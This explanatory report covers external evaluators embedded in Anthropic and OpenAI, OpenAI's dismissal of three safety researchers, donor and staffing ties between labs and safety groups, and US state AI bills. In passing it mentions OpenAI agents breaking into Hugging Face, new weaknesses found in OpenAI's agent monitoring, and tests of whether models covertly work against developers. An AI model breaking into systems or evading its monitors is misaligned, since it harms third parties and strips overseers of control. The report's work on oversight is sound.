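| First | Whatever Anthropic provides for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can challenge in public | None announced in October |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

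SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It has already published a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic says that after this review it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights.

A trial period makes some sense for biology, where a careless report could help somebody build a weapon. But Anthropic's approval right covers the whole report, not just the dangerous passages, and Anthropic alone decides when the trial ends. SecureBio therefore has a reason not to offend the company in the review that will determine its future access. Anthropic could reduce that pressure by letting SecureBio publish its conclusions now and limiting the approval right to technical detail about weapons.

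The consulting company Accenture is a more controversial choice. In September Anthropic named Faculty, an AI company that Accenture bought in 2026, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty will simulate attacks on Anthropic's models, test their safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. For now, Faculty has more limited access and publication rights than METR. Clubic reports that Anthropic and Accenture each plan to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years.

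Accenture does other business with Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group to help large firms adopt Claude, and Accenture planned to train about 30,000 of its staff to use the model. If Faculty found that Claude's safeguards were weak, it would be criticising a product that its parent company recommends to clients. This could lead Faculty to soften a report even if nobody at Accenture ordered it to, because Faculty's managers know what the rest of the company sells. Financial auditors face the same temptation, and American law bars them from selling most kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit.

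With annual revenue of around $70 billion, Accenture would survive the loss of Anthropic's fees more easily than a small nonprofit would. It also has a reputation with other clients to protect. Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, told Reuters that evaluators are only useful if people can trust what they report. These are good reasons to expect competent work, but the conflict of interest remains because a division of a very large company can still care a great deal about one important partner.

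Anthropic pays Accenture directly, although it says evaluators should not depend on it financially. It said the work was too urgent to wait for other funding, and that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, told CNBC that evaluators who rely on labs for revenue may "start rubber-stamping stuff" to stay in favour. Fathom has a position to promote, because it helped to draft legislation under which the government would license evaluators. But Anthropic's preference for other funding suggests it accepts much of the criticism.

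Critics of METR, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, argue that it isn't really independent of Anthropic, because it comes out of the AI safety movement, to which Anthropic also has ties. An evaluator that refuses a lab's money can still share the lab's assumptions. Accenture comes from outside that movement, so it may notice different things, but it has the commercial tie that METR avoids.

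### OpenAI dismisses three researchers

Embedded evaluators need employees who will talk to them. An outsider with access to millions of internal files still has to find the important ones, and an employee can often point them out in a minute. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers around the start of October 2026 therefore worried people well beyond the company.

The three were Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the METR and Redwood inquiry, and Balesni had also helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the AI commentator thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI dismissed them for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures, and that the misconduct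 went beyond sharing it with an outside firm.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him in person that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. He said the company gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any of OpenAI's intellectual property.

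On 8 October the researchers released a letter urging OpenAI to keep working with outside evaluators, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models and to protect open discussion. OpenAI replied the next day that it agreed with these recommendations. But it stood by the dismissals, as Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports. OpenAI said an investigation had found a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described, and that it had never fired anyone for raising safety concerns.

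Outsiders cannot check either account. OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled or which rule they broke. Employers often keep such matters private, and the details might be confidential. Nobody else has confirmed the conversations the researchers describe. Shortly before his dismissal, Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. The post gives some support to OpenAI's claim that it tolerates criticism, though it may also make his sudden departure look more suspicious.

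Both sides could be partly right. Employees who help outside investigators have to decide many times a day what they may share. If the rules are vague, they will probably break one eventually, and a company that wants to get rid of a critic can then find a real violation. OpenAI could also have found a serious breach that had nothing to do with the researchers' opinions.

Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. This is second-hand, and Balesni is in a dispute with OpenAI. But whichever account of the firing is true, an employee who knows only that OpenAI fired METR's main contact, and not what he did wrong, has an obvious reason to keep quiet when METR's staff ask a question.

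Korbak and Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI has not done so. On 22 October METR published the results of three weeks of testing, in which a METR employee and a Redwood employee found several new weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. In November OpenAI signed another agreement with METR.

### OpenAI's four assessors

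On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. California had just sued the company over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control of its AI systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary document from late September. In it, the leading labs accepted independent evaluation but did not settle how it should work.

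The assessors can see "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including versions of models saved during training, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Each has a limited task:

- Apollo Research will put six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice.
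- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful results. It can set its own priorities within that run. A second project, on monitoring, depends on further agreement.
- Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. The two sides intend to follow this with about eight weeks of broader work in early 2027.
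- Goodfire will examine the inner workings of models during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish some findings.

Apollo's publication terms are the most detailed. It will publish two reports, which will include the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, even if that information is the evidence for a conclusion. It may not ask for redactions just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

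OpenAI must also formally confirm anything Apollo learns by talking to staff before Apollo can publish it, unless Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that her team switched off a monitor for a week. If the system's logs show the gap, Apollo can report it, subject to redaction. If there are no logs and OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo can say only that the company declined and how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes, but it also gives the company a say over information that may exist only in its employees' memories.

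OpenAI also limits whom the assessors can talk to. Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, which retells an NPR report, describes a list of employees OpenAI has approved for substantive conversations. Assessors must involve management before they speak to anyone else, and they have no access to the company's internal Slack. After the October dismissals, the list might reassure the employees on it that they are allowed to talk. But it also lets OpenAI choose which employees the assessors hear from first, and an employee with a complaint about management is unlikely to raise it through management.

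Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI has said that an internal prototype was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face incident, so this rule could keep some of the most important findings private. Goodfire's project looks more like consulting than assessment. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, though it is still awkward for an assessor to work for a possible buyer.

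These arrangements fall short of the employee-like access that Altman promised in September. The main complaint in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* is that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. METR had asked for more, including a chance to study internal incidents, and OpenAI acknowledges in its announcement that the agreed scope is narrower than METR proposed. Korbak wrote that OpenAI was treating auditors as contractors hired for particular tasks.

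OpenAI told NPR that the industry has no established standards for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode criticised the narrow scope of METR's project but called the agreements reasonable collaborations if they are a first step. OpenAI may be more open than Anthropic in one respect, because its list of resources includes source code, though not necessarily the code that defines a model's architecture.

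The broader follow-up projects with METR and Transluce are still only intentions. Apollo's four-month engagement runs until about March 2027, and its two reports will give outsiders their first chance to see how much OpenAI redacts under the new terms.

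## Shared donors and staff moving between labs and safety groups

METR takes no money from labs or their employees, but its critics, including David Sacks, point to ties with Anthropic that involve no payment. Some of Anthropic's first investors also fund AI safety organisations, its founders have promised to give most of their wealth to charity, and staff move between the labs and the groups that study them. Most of these ties are public, and the dispute is over whether they amount to a coordinated campaign or merely connect people who already agree.

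### Investors who are also donors

Anthropic raised its first $124 million in May 2021. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, led the round. The other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Eric Schmidt, the former Google chairman.

Tallinn had earlier invested in DeepMind. He has funded AI safety work for more than a decade, lately through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants for him to make. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to build superintelligence. He signed its 2023 letter asking every lab, including Anthropic, to pause training the most powerful models for six months.

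Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, supply most of the money that Coefficient Giving distributes. The grantmaker, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to causes including AI safety, global health and animal welfare, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Many AI safety organisations depend on it. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, which helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, received $36 million in November 2025. Coefficient has acknowledged that it holds "a concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety and has asked other donors to correct its blind spots, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. Coefficient is Transformer's main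 funder, as the article discloses.

The closest personal tie is the marriage between Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and has said publicly that he has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. In 2017, before Anthropic existed, Open Philanthropy gave $30 million over three years to OpenAI, now Anthropic's main rival, and Karnofsky took a seat on OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy disclosed in its account of the grant that Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, was one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Daniela.

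Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into an unnamed nonprofit in early 2025, according to a Forbes report described in Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. Moskovitz says the shares are "entirely in our foundation" and bring him no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, says they did not go to Coefficient. The couple have not published the number of shares, but Forbes put the holding at up to 0.8 percent of Anthropic, which would be worth at most $12 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation of the company's stock market debut in November 2026. They gave up the chance to get richer from Anthropic, but their nonprofit will have more to give away if the company does well.

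### Pledges by founders, employees and Anthropic itself

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth. In March 2026 Transformer estimated this would come to $37.8 billion. The prospectus figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* show that the seven hold about 1.7 billion shares, worth $141 billion at the $83 offering price. Eighty percent of that is $113 billion, close to the $112 billion KSL reports.

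Employees have made their own pledges, which Anthropic matches with three shares for every one from longer-serving staff and one for every one from newer staff, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. About half of the staff take part, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. Anthropic has also put 5 percent of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, whose first commitment was $200 million to study AI's effects on workers.

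| Money | Whose it is | Approximate value | Who chooses the recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz and Tuna's shares | Early investors, now a nonprofit | Up to $12 billion at the debut valuation | The nonprofit |
| Co-founders' pledges | The founders | $112 billion at the offering price | Each founder |
| Employees' pledges | The employees | $23 billion | Each employee |
| Matching shares | Anthropic | $53 billion | The employee whose gift Anthropic matches |
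| Public Benefit Fund | Anthropic | $80 billion at about $95 a share | Anthropic |

The values for employees' pledges and matching shares are TechCrunch estimates, and some rows may overlap because the co-founders are employees too.

The matching scheme makes it hard to separate employees' money from the lab's. If a longer-serving engineer gives $100,000 in shares to a research group, Anthropic adds $300,000, so three-quarters of the total comes from the company. A nonprofit that refuses corporate money but accepts personal donations would have to decide whether to accept the match.

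Pledging shares to charity may also give employees some power inside Anthropic. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the filing creates a class of employee shares with votes on certain special matters, allotted almost entirely in proportion to the shares each person has pledged.

Little of this wealth can have reached AI safety organisations yet. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and some may not keep their promises to give. Some will donate to other causes, such as malaria nets or animal welfare. But Karnofsky has written that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the kinds of nonprofit that might review the company. He led the work on its updated safety policy, which requires that outside reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. A reviewer who owns no shares could satisfy a narrow reading of that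 rule while still hoping for a large donation from shareholding employees.

Groups that refuse donations from lab employees might also receive some indirectly through pooled funds. Coefficient invites outside donors who want to give more than $250,000 a year to join its funds. If Anthropic's founders gave through an AI safety fund there, their money would mix with other donors' money. Coefficient could deal with this by telling grantees which donors paid for each grant. When Smith asked Berger about the impression that Coefficient is the "Anthropic Foundation", Berger said it definitely was not.

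### How donated shares affect a grantee

If a lab's share price falls, a donor who holds a lot of its stock will have less to give, which could reduce a safety group's next grant. Money the group already has in the bank would not be affected.

Suppose a foundation has $10 billion, including $8 billion in one lab's shares, and gives away 5 percent of its assets each year, or $500 million. If the shares lose half their value, the foundation has $6 billion left and can give $300 million, a cut of 40 percent. If it had already reduced the holding to $500 million and put the proceeds into investments that did not fall, it could still give about $488 million. Selling early therefore removes most of the grantees' financial interest in the lab's share price, whoever the original investor was.

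Selling can also be expensive. Anthropic's valuation roughly quadrupled between February and November 2026, so a foundation that had sold everything in February would have forgone a great deal of money for its causes. Donors who expect AI to become more valuable as it becomes more dangerous have a further reason to wait, and Epoch makes a similar argument for holding AI stocks. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022 showed the risk of waiting. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a large donor to AI safety and related causes, and groups lost grants that his Future Fund had promised them.

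A donor's financial interest in a lab matters more for some grantees than for others. A charity that distributes malaria nets has no way to protect a lab's valuation, but an evaluator might do so by playing down a dangerous flaw in the lab's best-selling model. It might also have a reason to be hard on a competitor. When Redwood studied OpenAI's agents, its largest known funder drew most of its money from Moskovitz and his wife, whose nonprofit holds Anthropic shares. There is no evidence that this affected the work, and OpenAI chose Redwood. Moskovitz's fortune began with Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, is also an AI lab, so his financial interests don't all favour Anthropic.

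### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation has closer ties to OpenAI than Moskovitz and Tuna have to the lab they invest in, which other people run. In January 2026 the foundation held 26 percent of OpenAI, a stake worth roughly $130 billion, and all but one of its board members also sat on the company's board, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026).

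Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, presents this as an advantage because the foundation's stake grows as OpenAI succeeds, giving the foundation more to spend on charity. Orson Aguilar, who helps lead Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 organisations, asked whether OpenAI's was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk".

The coalition worries about control of the foundation, because the same directors have to look after a business and a charity whose interests may conflict, for instance over whether to fund research that could damage ChatGPT's reputation. It also worries about how much the foundation will pay out. The foundation is legally a public charity, so it is exempt from the rule that makes private foundations pay out about 5 percent of their assets a year, which would be $6.5 billion on assets of $130 billion. The coalition's third concern is that nearly all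 of the foundation's wealth is in one company, so a fall in AI valuations would shrink its giving just as OpenAI came under pressure to cut costs.

The foundation has pledged $25 billion for health and what it calls AI resilience, but at the start of 2026 it would not give a timetable. Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation, called the first round of grants, which totaled $40.5 million, "an embarrassingly small amount" given OpenAI's resources. OpenAI's foundation has since made larger grants, including some in September for cancer research and scientific datasets.

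Critics of OpenAI's arrangement often cite the California health insurers that converted from nonprofits to businesses in the 1990s. Their charitable assets went to new, separately governed foundations, such as the California Endowment. Defenders can point to Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls a drug company and funds a great deal of science from the company's profits. But that foundation has a fully independent board and a long record of large, predictable grants.

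PICO California, a network of religious and community groups, was an early recipient of the foundation's grants. It received $450,000 with no restrictions on its advocacy beyond the normal ones for charities. It belongs to the Eyes on OpenAI coalition and said it would stay and keep pressing for change, which counts against the simplest version of the worry. One grantee's experience isn't enough to establish how the foundation treats critics in general, especially as OpenAI had sent subpoenas to several nonprofits, including members of the coalition, during its legal fight with Elon Musk.

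The coalition wants the foundation to spread its investments. The foundation controls OpenAI through its right to appoint the company's directors, so it could sell some of its shares without losing control. A sale would protect grantees if the shares crashed, but the foundation and the company would still share a board.

### People who change sides

Joe Carlsmith joined Open Philanthropy in 2019 and led a team that examined how soon powerful AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. He left for Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) says that he showed the post to both organisations' communications staff before publishing it, but that he spoke only for himself.

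OpenAI hires from the same circles. It hired Mikita Balesni from Apollo Research and Tomek Korbak from the UK's AI Security Institute, then dismissed both in October. The OpenAI Foundation hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient to lead its work on preventing and treating disease. People also leave the labs for outside groups. Elizabeth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR, and Miles Brundage left OpenAI and started an institute that promotes independent auditing of labs.

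Anthropic also recruited Biden administration officials, including Tarun Chhabra and Elizabeth Kelly, according to *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom* (Wilcox, 2026). Kelly had run the American government institute that tests AI models. In January 2026 Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, a large think tank, joined the trust that can elect a majority of Anthropic's board (Anthropic, 2026). He had already planned to leave Carnegie.

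There seems to be no comprehensive public count of these moves, so it's unclear how common they are or whether Anthropic hires more people from safety groups than its rivals do. The nearest substitute is a count of conference registrations by Transformer, which found that nearly 30 Anthropic employees, including three recruiters, signed up for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026. That was more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the charitable causes that do the most good per dollar, and it has supplied much of AI safety's money and staff. The registrations show where Anthropic looks for people, but not how many it hires.

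Staff movement between labs and safety groups has benefits. An evaluator who has trained models at a lab knows where to look for problems, and a lab that hires an outside critic may become safer. But a researcher at a nonprofit may hope to work at a lab one day for several times the salary, which gives her a personal reason to avoid offending it, even if her employer has never taken its money.

### Fellows in government

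Fellowships place AI specialists in federal agencies and congressional offices, and non-government funders pay all or part of the cost. The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs one such programme. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became Horizon's first group of fellows. By late 2023, current and former fellows were working at the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and on the House Science and Senate Commerce committees.

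In 2023 the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which has sent scientists to Washington for half a century, placed a small group of AI specialists in Senate offices with support from companies that included OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. The companies gave this support directly, while at Horizon critics saw the influence of a donor who held Anthropic shares.

Fellows answer to the office where they work, and a senator who dislikes their advice can ignore it. Their work is a good example of the legislative subsidy that Hall and Deardorff described. The funder mainly influences which subjects get extra staff and, if it has a say in selection, which kind of expert arrives. Both examples are now three years old, and the programmes' donors may have changed.

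### The accusation of a coordinated campaign

Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made the best-known version of the charge in October 2025. He wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed it for a wave of state AI bills. Regulatory capture means that rules or regulators serve the regulated industry rather than the public. On this theory, Anthropic frightens lawmakers into passing rules that it can afford to follow but smaller competitors can't. Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Amodei rejected the charge and said his views were close to those of Vice President JD Vance, and that the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company.

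In September 2026 the accusation widened from Anthropic to the groups around it. In *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, a Washington Examiner investigation, Crozier (2026) wrote that Anthropic's allies back organisations that warn about AI. Three days earlier, Bass (2026) had claimed in a widely read social media post that METR and the Tarbell Center, which pays for journalists to cover AI, both depend on Moskovitz and Tuna's Anthropic shares. He argued that as the shares rise, these groups get more money to warn about AI, and that the warnings make Anthropic's products seem more powerful and regulation more likely. He concluded that METR was effectively on Anthropic's payroll.

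Parts of this are true. The shares exist, their value has risen greatly, and a charity that depends on them has an interest in Anthropic's success. Protos reported that Coefficient supplied most of Tarbell's funding as of 2025 and that Coefficient's grants archive lists two awards worth $3.7 million, but it did not verify Bass's wider claims.

Other parts go further than the evidence. Anthropic does not pay METR. Protos gives no figure for any grant from Coefficient to METR, whose known supporters include the British government and the Audacious Project. Bass also says that Anthropic stock makes up most of the assets of the Good Ventures Foundation, Moskovitz and Tuna's charity. The foundation's latest available tax filing reports $10.1 billion in assets and does not name Anthropic. If the foundation does hold the stock, adding the $7.7 billion in Bass's post, which is an upper estimate,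 would make it about 43 percent of the total. At November's valuation, it could have passed half.

The $43 billion figure, the largest in circulation, is even weaker evidence. It comes from Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine*, which describes a donor network around Moskovitz that hides its intentions behind the language of safety. The New York Post's summary, quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, divides the total into $5.9 billion already spent and $37.8 billion publicly pledged. The second amount is the same as Transformer's March estimate of what Anthropic's co-founders might give away, so it is probably money that nobody has donated yet and that could go to any cause. The Post's summary also says $611 million, about 1.4 percent of the total, went to candidates, political groups and AI safety organisations. Pixel Envy calls the Post's presentation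 deceptive.

Tarbell says that neither it nor its donors control what its fellows write. Its director, Cillian Crosson, repeated this to the Washington Examiner in November 2025 for the article *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. This answers the charge that donors censor stories better than the charge that they influence which subjects get covered, because a donor who pays for more reporters on AI will get more stories about AI, whatever conclusions the reporters reach.

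Sharing donors with a political group does not prove that a lab is running a campaign through it. Gold's *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs* reports that OpenAI does not give to super PACs, but that Brockman and several of the company's top investors have together given more than $100 million to Leading the Future, which opposes state AI laws. Anthropic has given $20 million of company money to Public First Action, which is on the other side of that dispute, and the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* reports a separate gift from Amodei. In both cases, the personal donations are evidence of what the donors want, but not necessarily of what the company asked for.

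### Coordination or agreement?

The best reply to the accusation is that Open Philanthropy was funding work on AI risk in 2015, six years before Anthropic was founded. By October 2023 it had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI models, according to Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*. Carlsmith recalls that his team's hypotheses in 2019 came down to "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". People who already believed this went on to start a lab, fund research groups and advise Congress, so it is unsurprising that they still say similar things. But this explains only where the beliefs came from. A donor or grantee who was sincere in 2019 could still have acquired a reason to go easy on Anthropic as its shares rose in value.

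Criticism from grantees is better evidence about the present. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" in a statement titled "MisAnthropic", according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. Open Philanthropy had funded the centre. At least 80 people signed, including Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute with Tallinn and others. Tegmark urged people to think twice before buying the shares, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). The timing suggests that the centre was not trying to protect Anthropic's valuation.

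The signatories and Sacks both accuse Anthropic of self-serving lobbying but disagree about its direction. Sacks says Anthropic promotes too much state regulation, while the Center for AI Safety says Anthropic tried to weaken bills in California and New York.

The statement is imperfect evidence of independence. The centre's Open Philanthropy funding dates from 2023 or earlier, so it may have had little funding left to lose, and its director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised xAI, a competitor. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, complains that Coefficient refuses to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Coefficient might equally think that PauseAI's campaign to halt AI development would not work. A donor that never funds the harshest critics will rarely need to punish a grantee, so its grantees would look more independent than they are.

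Some coordination does happen. Anthropic has advertised for someone to run advocacy campaigns across several organisations. A person familiar with the matter told Matsakis that in 2023 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy was coordinating with the Center for a New American Security, both funded by Open Philanthropy. Groups that want the same law often plan together, and they can do so without a hidden sponsor. Sacks and Bass go further and allege that the groups say what they do because it helps Anthropic.

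Messages or contracts would be the most direct proof of coordination. In the dispute over Google and New America, emails showed the think tank's president worrying about a donor. Bass relies on financial links and shared careers, and cites no message in which Anthropic or a donor told a grantee what to say. Wilcox notes that a communications firm sought interviews for Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit Anthropic in September and warned of catastrophe. The firm's involvement would suggest coordination if Anthropic or one of its donors had hired it, but would be much weaker evidence if Coxon had.

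The groups' behaviour can also be revealing when Anthropic's interests diverge from safety. If the groups work for Anthropic, they should have defended it when it dropped its promise to pause development in February 2026, or when a draft bill it had shared with Congress leaked that autumn. If they simply share its original beliefs, they should have objected. The Center for AI Safety criticised the first change, and Nathan Calvin of Encode criticised the draft bill, and Amodei replied at length, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. These cases point more to shared beliefs than to coordination, but they provide little evidence about the groups that kept quiet.

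A researcher could run a broader test with Coefficient's grants archive by listing the AI groups it funded in 2023, recording which later criticised Anthropic in public, and comparing how often critics and non-critics won new grants. Critics might lose funding for unrelated reasons, so the test would need to compare groups of similar size doing similar work. It would also need to include applicants Coefficient turned down, whom only Coefficient could identify. If critics of Anthropic lost their grants more often than comparable critics of OpenAI, that would be much stronger evidence that these ties affect funding than a list of personal connections.

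## Alliances and conflicts over AI legislation

Labs and outside groups have to take sides publicly when a legislature considers a bill. In California, the analysis that committee staff publish before a hearing lists the bill's supporters and opponents and often names the group behind an amendment. The legislator who introduces a bill there is its author, while its "sponsor" is usually an outside organisation that proposed it or helped write it.

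The table compares four legislative fights. The first bill failed and the others became law.

| Bill | Labs | Safety and advocacy groups | Academics and think tanks | Trade groups | Main changes to the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (2024, vetoed) | OpenAI, Google and Meta against. Anthropic sought changes, then gave qualified support. Elon Musk of xAI in favour | The Center for AI Safety's political arm and Encode were among the sponsors | Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in favour. Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng against | Mostly against | Weaker powers to act before harm occurs. No new Frontier Model Division |
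| SB 53, California (2025) | Anthropic in favour. OpenAI wanted other agreements to count as compliance | Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored it | Scholars from Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie led the report behind it | Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress against. California Chamber of Commerce sought changes | Legislators added outside audits, then removed them. Revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million |
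| RAISE Act, New York (2025) | Anthropic criticised parts of it. OpenAI now says it has supported it | Encode in favour | Hinton and Bengio in favour | The AI Alliance against | Lower fines. No ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk |
| SB 813 and AB 1405, California (2026) | OpenAI endorsed both on the day the governor signed them | Fathom sponsored SB 813. Encode and Secure AI Project sought changes to it | Four academics in favour of SB 813 | TechNet against SB 813. California Chamber of Commerce sought changes | In SB 813, legislators gained two appointments to the new commission, and an audit does not settle a lawsuit |

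Think tanks rarely appear on lists of a bill's supporters and opponents. Many, including Brookings and Carnegie, take no institutional position on bills and let their scholars write or testify for themselves. A lab that funds a think tank will therefore rarely get a formal endorsement, but it may get research that helps its side.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans before training, be able to shut a model down and undergo outside audits. OpenAI argued that Congress should set such rules. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that he doubted Congress would act, and that he was asking large labs only to do "what they've already committed to doing", according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*.

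Anthropic instead negotiated changes to the bill. In July 2024 it asked Wiener to drop the planned regulator and focus on penalties after a disaster rather than enforcement beforehand. He accepted much of this in August, which weakened the bill somewhat. Dario Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that he was not certain (Campus Technology, *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation*, 2024). OpenAI, Google and Meta stayed opposed, and Newsom vetoed the bill.

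Newsom then asked Li of Stanford HAI, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the think tank Carnegie, to lead a working group on frontier models. Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out its recommendations, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The working group probably influenced the law more than any formal endorsement did. Li's institute takes corporate money, and Cuéllar joined Anthropic's trust seven months after the group's report came out. Such ties are common in this field, and there is no evidence that a lab steered the group.

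SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but not to meet a particular safety standard. In July 2025 the Assembly committee added annual outside audits, starting in 2030, and limited the bill to companies with revenue above $100 million. The law Newsom signed in September has no audit requirement and sets the revenue threshold at $500 million. It isn't clear who persuaded legislators to make either change.

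Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, days before the final vote (Anthropic, 2025). It was the first large AI company to do so, and KQED called its support "a big win for Wiener". Wiener could now point to a leading lab willing to follow such rules, which opponents had argued would hold back American AI.

OpenAI had taken a different approach in August. In a letter to Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked him to treat a developer as complying with California's rules if it signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The letter did not mention SB 53.

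OpenAI and its critics still disagree about whether this was opposition. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said in October 2025 that the company had not opposed SB 53 but only sought to harmonise it with other standards. Fortune reports that OpenAI lobbied against it. Kwon's description may be formally correct, but the change OpenAI wanted would have let a lab satisfy a binding state law by signing a voluntary agreement elsewhere. That would have removed much of the law's force for any lab that signed.

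A year later, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter. It proposed requiring labs to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet stronger cybersecurity requirements. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, on the risk that compliance costs would create a "moat" against smaller competitors. OpenAI itself had warned in 2025 that large firms could absorb compliance costs that young firms could not. The $500 million threshold protects start-ups for now, so these costs would be a barrier mainly if California later extended the rules to them. Kimura also thinks the safeguards may be necessary, so the proposal could both reduce a danger and help OpenAI.

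### New York's RAISE Act

New York legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, complained that it was too broad and could expose smaller companies to large fines for technical violations. Alex Bores, who wrote the bill with Senator Andrew Gounardes, replied that it covered only developers that spent more than $100 million on computing. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and several universities, ran advertisements against the bill that autumn.

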